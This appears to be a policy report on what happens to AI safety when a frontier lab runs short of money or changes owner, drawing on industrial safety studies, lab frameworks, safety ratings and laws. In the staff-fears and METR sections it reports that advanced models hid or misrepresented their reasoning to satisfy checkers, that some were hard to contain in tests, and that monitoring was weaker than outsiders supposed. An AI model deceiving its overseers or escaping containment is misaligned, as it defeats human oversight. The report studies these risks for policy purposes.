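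Keeping the old staff helped less than one might expect. The engineer at Lac-Mégantic knew the line well, and many workers at Texas City had been there under Amoco, but they could maintain safety practices only while the new owner gave them enough colleagues, time and working equipment. Losing experienced staff was reliably harmful, as Union Pacific found, so keeping them seems necessary but not sufficient.

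Two railway mergers suggest that planning may help preserve safety. The Conrail buyers had plans and had problems with documents and training. Union Pacific had no such plan, and five employees died in one summer. But Union Pacific was also absorbing a railway in worse shape, and two cases are not enough to separate the effect of planning from that of an easier merger.

The accident cases come from inquiries, while the reactor case comes from a study of a whole industry. Nobody has done a study like Hausman's for refineries or small railways, and one might find that the average takeover had no effect on safety. The conditions in the table are therefore a better guide to what makes a handover dangerous than to how often one will go wrong.

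By these conditions, the sale of a frontier lab would look more like Texas City than like a reactor sale. No American agency licenses frontier models or has to approve a transfer of weights on safety grounds. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable model in 2026 because of weak safeguards, it had to use export controls. A lab would also gain less than a reactor owner from avoiding a stoppage. A model that invents figures loses customers quickly, as a faulty reactor loses sales. But a lab that skips a test for help with biological weapons gets its model to market sooner, and suffers no loss unless somebody misuses the model and investigators trace the harm back to it.

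An AI lab's safety staff can also leave far more easily than a reactor's operators, whose licences are of little use elsewhere. But a specialist buyer might already have good practices of its own. The three largest owners held more than a third of American nuclear capacity by 2011, according to Davis and Wolfram, and experience from many plants probably contributed to the gains. Google or Anthropic would bring similar experience to another lab's models, while a lender or a rocket company would bring less.

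Time would be the hardest condition to meet. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern first filed their plan in December 2025, were still answering questions the following summer, and expect integration to take three years after approval. A bankrupt lab might have 40 days. That is enough time for the first step in the railways' plan, which is to keep both companies' safety programmes running separately until somebody has compared them. Until then, the buyer would have to keep paying the lab's safety team and hold back any new model that had not passed the old tests.

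## What shortage of money does to safety before any sale

A buyer can keep a failed lab's safety programme running only if the programme still works on the day of the sale. A lab would probably be short of money for many months before it reached a bankruptcy court, and its managers would be looking for things to cut throughout. Much of what went wrong at the Texas City refinery had started under Amoco, before BP owned it.

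Economists have studied how weak finances affect safety in airlines, factories, mines and oil fields. It helps to distinguish firms in trouble because they have little left to lose from those in trouble because they have little cash. In late 2026 OpenAI was struggling to raise cash but, at its valuation, still had a great deal to lose.

### Why a failing firm might take less care

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $200 million accident from 3% to 1%. The measure prevents $4 million of expected harm, four times its cost. If the company is worth $100 million, the accident would wipe it out, so the measure reduces the owners' expected loss by 2% of $100 million, or $2 million, and they buy it. If the company is worth $5 million, the measure reduces their expected loss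 by only $100,000, and they don't buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court cannot collect damages that a company does not have the money to pay. Hausman's caveat about reactors that are close to closing rests on similar reasoning.

A company can also neglect safety while it still has plenty to lose. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that safety spending pays off slowly, and that serious accidents are so rare that managers find the benefit hard to prove to investors. Wages and cloud bills, however, are due every month. A lab with six weeks of cash might be unable to afford a round of testing even if it knew the testing would pay for itself within three years.

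Departures would probably make this worse. People with good offers elsewhere can leave a struggling company first. If three of the five people who understand a safety test resign, the other two may keep running it without noticing that it no longer catches much. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects the big labs to lose only a little of their talent in a crash, because many AI researchers are "missionaries not mercenaries". That may be true, but missionaries would have their own reason to leave if they saw the lab cutting its safety work.

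However, an accident that a rich firm would survive can close a weak one. Suppose a company's assets would fetch only $5 million at auction, but its business will be worth $80 million to its owners if it survives the year. An accident would frighten off its lenders and close it. The same safety measure now saves the owners 2% of $80 million, or $1.6 million, so they should buy it if they can find the cash.

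This works only if somebody reacts to the accident. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, notes that airline passengers, employees and insurers have strong reasons to watch airlines' safety and penalise those that spend too little on it. AI customers may be more forgiving, since OpenAI kept growing after the Hugging Face incident.

### Airlines

Rose, an economist then at MIT, collected accident records and accounts for 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She tested whether an airline's operating margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next. She used the previous year's margin because accidents cost money, so profits and accidents in the same year would be linked even if poor finances had no effect on safety. She also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and the general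 improvement in air safety over time.

Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, and the link was clearest among small and midsize airlines. Because the average airline had only about 1.3 accidents a year, most of them not fatal, several earlier studies with smaller samples had found little connection. Rose therefore also looked at incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident. In the 1980s incidents were almost thirty times as common as accidents, and they showed the same pattern, though careful airlines may report more of their incidents than careless ones. Bad management could both lower profits and cause accidents, so her study doesn't prove that the shortage of money was the cause.

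A later study by Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in data on 133 American airlines and 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. According to the university, airlines were most at risk when they were very close to their profit targets. For every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its target, an accident was 7% less likely. Madsen suspects that people who can nearly reach a goal take risks to get there without realising it.

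The two findings may be compatible, since an airline can miss its target and still be profitable. If Madsen is right, the most dangerous time for a lab might be the quarter before a stock market listing, when a slightly earlier release could raise its revenue to what investors expect.

### Factories and mines

Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records that American employers must keep, covering more than 25,000 workplaces from 2002 to 2009, to the accounts of the parent companies. They followed the same workplaces over time to rule out lasting differences between, say, a foundry and an office. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical variation in their sample, injuries at its workplaces rose by 5.6% the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. They note that this is more than other researchers' estimates of how much an inspection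 that ends in a fine changes injury rates.

Debt might rise for reasons connected with injuries, so they also looked at three events that changed companies' cash for unrelated reasons:

- In 2004 a tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits.
- In 2008 the credit markets froze. Injuries rose at companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
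- Oil prices swung widely during the 2000s. When they rose, injuries fell at the non-oil workplaces of companies that also produced oil.

The three estimates imply that a typical variation in cash flow changes injuries by 8% to 12%. Each has a weakness. For example, the indebted companies of 2008 differed from the others in several ways, and the oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies. But the three events affected largely different companies, so one hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations, but it was small and counted violations instead of injuries.

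These injuries also cost companies money through lost working time, higher wages for dangerous jobs and lawsuits. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate the cost at roughly $99,000 per injury, though they warn against taking the figure too literally. Firms short of money therefore seem to have cut safety spending even when injuries were likely to cost them more later than they saved.

High demand can also make work less safe. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. Higher prices gave the mines more money for safety, but also meant they gave up more revenue for each hour spent on safety instead of digging. Injuries and rule-breaking rose substantially when prices rose. Injuries fell when a mine received extra cash without a stronger reason to dig.

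An AI lab is in a similar position, because delaying a release loses more revenue when customers are eager. In a bust where customers cut back, a lab would lose less by being cautious but would also have less money to spend on precautions. If funding dried up while customers kept buying, a lab would be short of money for testing and would still have a strong reason to release quickly. OpenAI was closest to this second situation in late 2026, when its revenue was growing fast and its funding round was falling short.

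### Texas oil producers

Boomhower's study of Texas oil producers comes closest to testing limited liability directly. An oil well that has stopped producing needs a cement plug, or it may leak into groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars and earns nothing, so some producers went out of business and left the job to the state. In 2001 and 2002 Texas collected about a third of the fines it imposed on producers. When it failed to collect, the reason was most often that the company had closed and had no assets.

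From March 2002 the state required every producer to have a bond, usually an insurer's promise to pay for any damage the producer left behind. At typical rates then, a sound company might pay an insurer $500 a year for a $25,000 bond, which covered up to ten wells, and a company that looked likely to fail might pay $3,750. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month set by the date it had first registered. Because producers could not choose a later month, Boomhower could compare those that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one.

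The table gives the estimated share of producers that left the industry each year, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Years run from March to February.

| Producers by size | Year before the rule | Year of the rule | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
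| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

*Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015), an earlier version of the work, found that the companies that left had committed 42% more violations per well than those that stayed. The companies that left were also more than twice as likely to own wells that would cost over two years' revenue to plug.

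Many of the wells went to other producers. Among the smaller companies, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year of the rule, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. For their better leases, the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, concludes that larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production. Some costly wells, which may have done more harm than good, stopped producing.

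Safety improved as well. Departing companies left behind 65% fewer unplugged wells relative to the leases they had held. Violations of the water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the drop came from small drillers. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. These before-and-after figures are weaker evidence than the figures on departures, because something else might have changed at the same time.

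The Texas companies were small but not necessarily short of cash, so the study shows what happens when owners have little to lose. It also shows that a rule can determine who takes over the assets. Insurers charged the riskiest companies more, and some of those companies sold their wells. Lenders did not choose the new owners, and no court held an auction.

NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Low-value wells tended to pass to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not. Small companies may run old wells more cheaply, but a large company can also escape a future bill by selling to one that will never pay it. The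 bonds may be too small to prevent this. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* uses the states' own data to put the cost of plugging and cleaning up wells at $151.3 billion, and describes a shortfall that taxpayers could have to cover.

### What writers on AI expect from a crash

Some people who worry about AI would welcome a crash. Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, expects one to leave executives distracted and short of funds, turn journalists against them, and make it easier to restrict what the labs do. One reader objected that the essay did not explain how anyone would use this opportunity. Remmelt also bet $5,000 against $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus, lists three conditions, at least two of which had to be met for Remmelt to win: annual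 revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter with less than $8.5 billion of data centre sales at Nvidia. Remmelt has lost, because OpenAI and Anthropic each brought in several times their annual threshold in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The idea that a weakened industry lobbies less effectively is still plausible. But in the sell-off of late 2026, investors sold AI shares because they expected tougher regulation, so the prospect of regulation may have helped weaken the industry.

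*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay on a forum for AI safety researchers, argues that if language models turn out to be a bubble, they were not leading to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), so researchers would have more time to prepare. This doesn't follow, because a technology can keep improving while the companies that sell it go bankrupt, as happened with railways. The essay acknowledges that AI could transform the economy during a bubble. The signs of stagnation it cites, such as slow progress outside coding, are also out of date. A reply below the essay estimates that a crash might leave the largest training runs of 2031 with a third of the computing power they would otherwise have. They would still be dozens of times larger than those behind the models of late 2025. Researchers would have some extra time, but probably not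 many years.

The same essay is more convincing about the downsides. It predicts that funders will move on, journals will lose interest, and talented young people will avoid a field that looks like part of the hype. It suggests that safety researchers prepare by pointing to harm that AI already does and working more closely with AI ethics researchers.

Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks the labs' research would mostly survive a crash, because investors have already committed much of the money for computing power. He worries more about how politicians would react. Experts on advanced AI earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected, and a crash would look like proof that they were wrong, even if progress continued. He thinks safety rules would suffer most, because the American right dislikes regulation and the left distrusts Silicon Valley's claims of rapid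 progress. He advises advocates to keep quiet for a while after a crash instead of explaining what they had really meant.

Leicht wrote in 2025, after the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. By late 2026, politicians had reasons to worry about AI whatever happened to share prices, including the weak safeguards that led to export controls on Anthropic's Fable. A crash would therefore probably do less damage to the case for safety rules than he feared. Governments might still hesitate to impose costs on companies that were laying people off.

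Chatham House expects American labs that lose their funding to cut staff, and safety teams would be vulnerable for the reasons Cohn and Wardlaw give. A falling share of computing power for safety research, shorter testing periods before release, and unfilled posts on the teams that monitor models would be better evidence of this than dismissals alone. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, while it was trying to raise money, but its dispute with them is about confidential information and dissent, not budgets.

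### How far the older evidence applies to AI

The studies support a modest prediction that a lab short of cash will let some routine precautions slip. The accidents they measure are frequent and mostly minor, and the effects are moderate. The studies cannot show how much a shortage of money raises the chance of a catastrophe, and there are too few frontier labs to run the same statistical analysis on them.

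The effect might well be larger in AI, because most of the harm from a misused model would fall on people who never dealt with the lab, whereas a factory owner pays for part of every injury. Airlines and mines also had government inspectors throughout the periods studied, while nobody licenses frontier models.

A pandemic could cost several trillion dollars, more than any pure-play lab is worth, so even a thriving lab's owners would bear only part of the loss. Financial trouble would worsen the judgment-proof problem more for medium-sized disasters, such as an attack by AI agents that did $50 billion of damage. A healthy Anthropic or OpenAI could pay for that damage, so its shareholders would want to prevent it. If a lab's debts already exceeded its value, its shareholders would have almost nothing left to lose.

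A requirement like the one in Texas would put a price on some of this risk, because insurers could charge a lab more if it tested poorly or was close to running out of money. But insurers in Texas had the records of thousands of oil producers, and they have no comparable record of AI disasters. The cost would also fall most heavily on the labs with the least money, which would push frontier AI towards Google, Microsoft and a well-funded Anthropic. The larger producers who took over in Texas had better safety records, but nobody has shown that richer AI companies are more careful.

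## How AI companies' safety commitments have held up so far

The leading AI labs have all rewritten their safety promises without a change of ownership. Several AI companies have changed their owner or legal structure, but no frontier lab has yet gone through a bankruptcy sale.

### Four changes of owner or structure

| Change | Safety promise beforehand | Staff | Published policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
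| Google buys DeepMind, 2014 | An ethics board and no military use | Two of three founders stayed for more than a decade | A safety framework from 2024; Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025 |
| Inflection's staff join Microsoft, 2024 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | Most left for Microsoft | None from Inflection; Microsoft published a framework in 2025 |
| OpenAI restructures, 2025 | Non-profit control, capped returns for investors | Leading safety researchers had left the year before | The same framework, plus conditions from two attorneys general |
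| SpaceX buys xAI, 2026 | A safety framework published in 2025 | Half of the twelve co-founders had gone within days | An updated framework that reviewers called non-binding |

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London research company, for a reported £400 million. According to press accounts, Google promised DeepMind's founders that it would set up an ethics board and keep the company's technology out of military and surveillance work. Google never published the names of the board's members. The founders also negotiated with Google for independence, asking for a legal structure like a charity's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended those talks in 2021, and The Wall Street Journal reported that oversight went instead to a council made up mostly of senior Google executives.

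DeepMind's Streams app, which warned hospital doctors about kidney injury, used the records of 1.6 million patients in London. DeepMind said it would never connect the data to Google's accounts, products or services, and it appointed a panel of independent reviewers. In 2018 it announced that the Streams team would move into Google, and it disbanded the panel. Critics called this a broken promise. DeepMind replied that the hospitals would still control the data.

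Google also weakened its promise on military use. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, and in February 2025 Google removed from its public principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Its work on safety research held up better. Google was willing to pay for this work, though not to accept limits on its own control. DeepMind kept its main researchers for years and published its first safety framework in 2024.

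Inflection, a chatbot company that Mustafa Suleyman co-founded after leaving Google, joined Google, Microsoft and four others in 2023 in promising the White House to test models before release and protect their weights. Most of its staff moved to Microsoft in March 2024, and the remaining company then signed a further pledge in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Inflection is not among the twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That did little harm, since it had stopped training frontier models, but the case shows that a hire-and-license deal can leave a safety promise with a company that no longer needs it, while the people who would have carried it out go to work under another company's rules. In this case, Microsoft had made the same White House commitments and has since written its own framework.

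xAI's record was poor before SpaceX bought it in February 2026. It published a draft framework in early 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version, and released its Grok 4 model before finishing it. The best evidence on what happened next comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating that a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology issues about twice a year. Between the winter and summer editions xAI fell from a D to an F, and from fourth place to seventh. It also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

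The takeover probably explains only part of that decline. One of the reviewers' main complaints was that Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including minors, a scandal that broke before the sale. The institute had also added a new indicator for serious incidents, which would have lowered xAI's mark under any owner. SpaceX had owned the company for only four months when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June.

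### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI lost more safety staff before its restructuring than because of it. In July 2023, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI throughout this period.

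That board had already tried to use its power and failed. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were gone. Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, which gave them a financial reason to want him back. A trust or foundation meant to protect safety rules could fail in a crisis the same way, because staff and investors can defeat it by threatening to leave.

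In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control. It withdrew the idea five months later, after former employees objected and it talked to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap on investors' returns but kept the non-profit's power over the board, and it included safety conditions that the two attorneys general negotiated. OpenAI also kept its safety framework. In May 2026 it published a second document to meet new legal requirements and said that the original framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

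The two attorneys general in the OpenAI case had leverage that nobody had in the other three cases, because OpenAI wanted them not to oppose its plan. They used it to get written conditions. DeepMind's founders had little leverage over Google after selling it their company.

### How the pause promises weakened

Under early safety frameworks, if tests showed that a model had a dangerous capability, the company would stop until it had suitable safeguards. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, explains that one original aim was to give companies a strong reason to build safeguards in time, because they had ruled out training certain models without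 them.

Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which sets out recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports with provision for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the change as a retreat from a unilateral pause to the "consideration" of one, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

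*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, gives the best defence of the change. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI welcomed the risk reports but worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its safety framework by reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Amodei's Race to the Top predicts that competitors will copy good practices, but in this case Anthropic, the supposed leader, followed OpenAI towards weaker ones.

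The institute's reviewers found much the same at other companies:

- Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, the use of models inside the company, and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). But it has in effect dropped its earlier commitments to pause, and it is unclear who could halt a release against the wishes of its executives.
- Meta added provisions on losing control of a model, while also retreating on pausing. It does not disclose its thresholds, and its board has no defined power over releases.
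- xAI names some thresholds but no person or body to act on them.

The frameworks therefore cover more dangers than before but commit the companies to less. This happened during a boom, so lack of money was probably not the cause. In the same month that it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic gave up its pause promise, perhaps because it could have lost its place at the frontier if it alone had stopped training.

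A shakeout could make the conditional promises stronger or weaker. With five labs at the frontier, each can usually point to a careless rival. If only Anthropic and Google remained, they could check on each other fairly easily. But the leading labs have said they would support a joint pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. If Alibaba or SpaceX stayed close behind, that condition would be as hard to meet as it is now.

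### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports matter more now that its pause promise is gone. The first, a 2025 pilot, rated the risk that Claude would cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work or otherwise acting on its own as "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The 186-page report of August 2026 covers misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic rated the first of these risks as low rather than very low.

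METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

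Anthropic has disclosed some embarrassing lapses, several of which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Graders saw models' written reasoning during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good rather than honest reasoning. Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. In one instance, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring.

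Anthropic deserves credit for giving critics this much material, which few companies in any industry would do. The material is still worrying for anyone who might take over its models. If the models are safe mostly because they can't yet do much damage, that protection shrinks with each new version, and the buyer would need to build better monitoring than Anthropic had.

Outside checks on the other candidates are patchier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI did not take part.

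### Fears among staff

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, some of which had been hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people checking. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and researchers feared these executives would put profits first.

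OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and people with strong fears are more likely to talk to a reporter. But two dozen is a lot of sources, and neither company denied having the problem. If the labs do keep their best models to themselves, the buyer of a failed lab could acquire models that no customer had used and that the lab's own staff thought too dangerous to release. If those staff had resigned, the buyer might not learn why they thought so.

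OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October makes it harder to know how freely staff can raise safety concerns. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust" by violating clear policies on sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no details of what the three had shared.

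Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models' thinking, and the researchers said in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In their letter, they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors and said that the way it had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

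Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared. The dismissals likely give other employees who deal with outside evaluators a reason to say less, weeks after Altman promised evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Evaluators such as METR are also best placed to tell a future buyer what is wrong with a lab's models.

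### Rating the likely heirs

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is the latest broad comparison of companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, press reports and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using absolute standards and deciding for themselves how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores. An A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

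| Likely heir | Overall | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C− | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D− | D− | F |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.65 (F) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Not graded | | | |

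Even the best companies did badly on "existential safety", which means a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers thought none of them had an explicit strategy, and that the top three scored higher mostly because of their research.

Anthropic leads OpenAI by roughly one step on the scale, such as from C to C+, while Google DeepMind leads xAI by about four. On this evidence, it matters much less which of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google controls frontier AI than whether one of them does instead of SpaceX. Among the hyperscalers, Google rates close to the pure-play labs and Meta well below them. Microsoft and Amazon both have frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the index doesn't show how well they follow them.

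Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that several of the index's panel members share its concerns. That could explain why every company got a low mark, but it would not obviously favour Anthropic over Google. Mistral, a French developer that came last, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. This is a fair objection for customers who want to build such controls, but users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

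The index also rewards companies for disclosure. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, and a company that does careful work in private would look the same as one that does none. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that its method may undervalue safety culture. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, which a new owner of a failed lab would need to do from the first day. The evidence also ends before the Hugging Face incident, METR's October review and the OpenAI dismissals, so the marks for OpenAI and Anthropic may be too generous.

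A tracker that uses a different method partly supports the ranking. It measures how models behave as autonomous agents, regardless of what their makers publish, and open-weight models did worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

### Laws that would bind a new owner

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also counts Illinois among the states with such laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws put duties only on model developers, not on the companies that supply computing power.

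In California a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to. That definition leads to different results for different buyers:

- If Microsoft or SpaceX bought a whole lab, the lab would still be a developer and would still need a framework. The new owner could weaken the framework, provided that it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- If Google bought only the weights and code, it would already be a developer in its own right. Its own framework would presumably have to cover the purchased model, and the seller's would lapse.
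- If a lender or investment fund took the weights and never trained anything, it would probably have no duties at all.

New York's legislature addressed the third problem in the RAISE Act. The version passed in June 2025 treated anyone who acquired all the rights in a frontier model as its developer from then on. New York later agreed to rewrite much of the Act to match California's law, and the clause may not have survived.

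California's law also protects employees who tell the authorities or managers about catastrophic dangers, and it would continue to do so under a new owner. It probably does not cover an employee who talks to a private evaluator, as Korbak did.

The European Union's AI Act has a wider reach. It applies, roughly, to any company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. That would probably include a buyer that kept selling a failed lab's model. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models' weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Most of the leading labs have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused, and a buyer could refuse too.

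*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that Congress is considering. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main requirement | Effect on the buyer of a failed lab |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published frameworks and independent assessors, with no binding federal safety standards | Would need a framework if it counted as a developer |
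| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Would need approval for new models, perhaps not for those already on sale |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, testing models before internal use as well as release | The evaluators could see for themselves if a new owner cut the safety team |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, could let a new owner avoid its requirements. Like California's law, it covers companies that have trained a frontier model, defined as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. To count as large, a developer must also have had more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the previous three years, including its affiliates. Once it qualifies as large, it has 90 days to publish a framework.

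If creditors put a failed lab's models into a new company, as the US government did with General Motors' factories, that company would have no revenue or spending from earlier years and could argue that it wasn't yet a large developer. Even if it qualified as one on its first day, it could run the models for three months without publishing a framework. Including a 40-day sale, outsiders could go more than four months without knowing which safety rules applied.

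None of the laws in California, New York or the EU requires a safety plan when a lab changes hands, and neither do the FRONTIER Act's rules on frameworks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford mention no such requirement in any of the three bills. American railways, by contrast, have had to write safety plans for large mergers since 2002. The closest provision in the AI bills is the MONITOR Act's approval requirement. It resembles a reactor licence but applies to a model's release, and a change of owner would not obviously trigger it.

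The US government has been acting without a new law. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners in the summer of 2026, at the government's request, so that officials could assess it. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor who already knew a lab's models could tell a bankruptcy judge or a buyer which safeguards had to keep running.

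The SAFE AI Act would do the most to constrain a company that took over a failed lab, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Its emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once and is the part most likely to matter if a lab failed in 2027.
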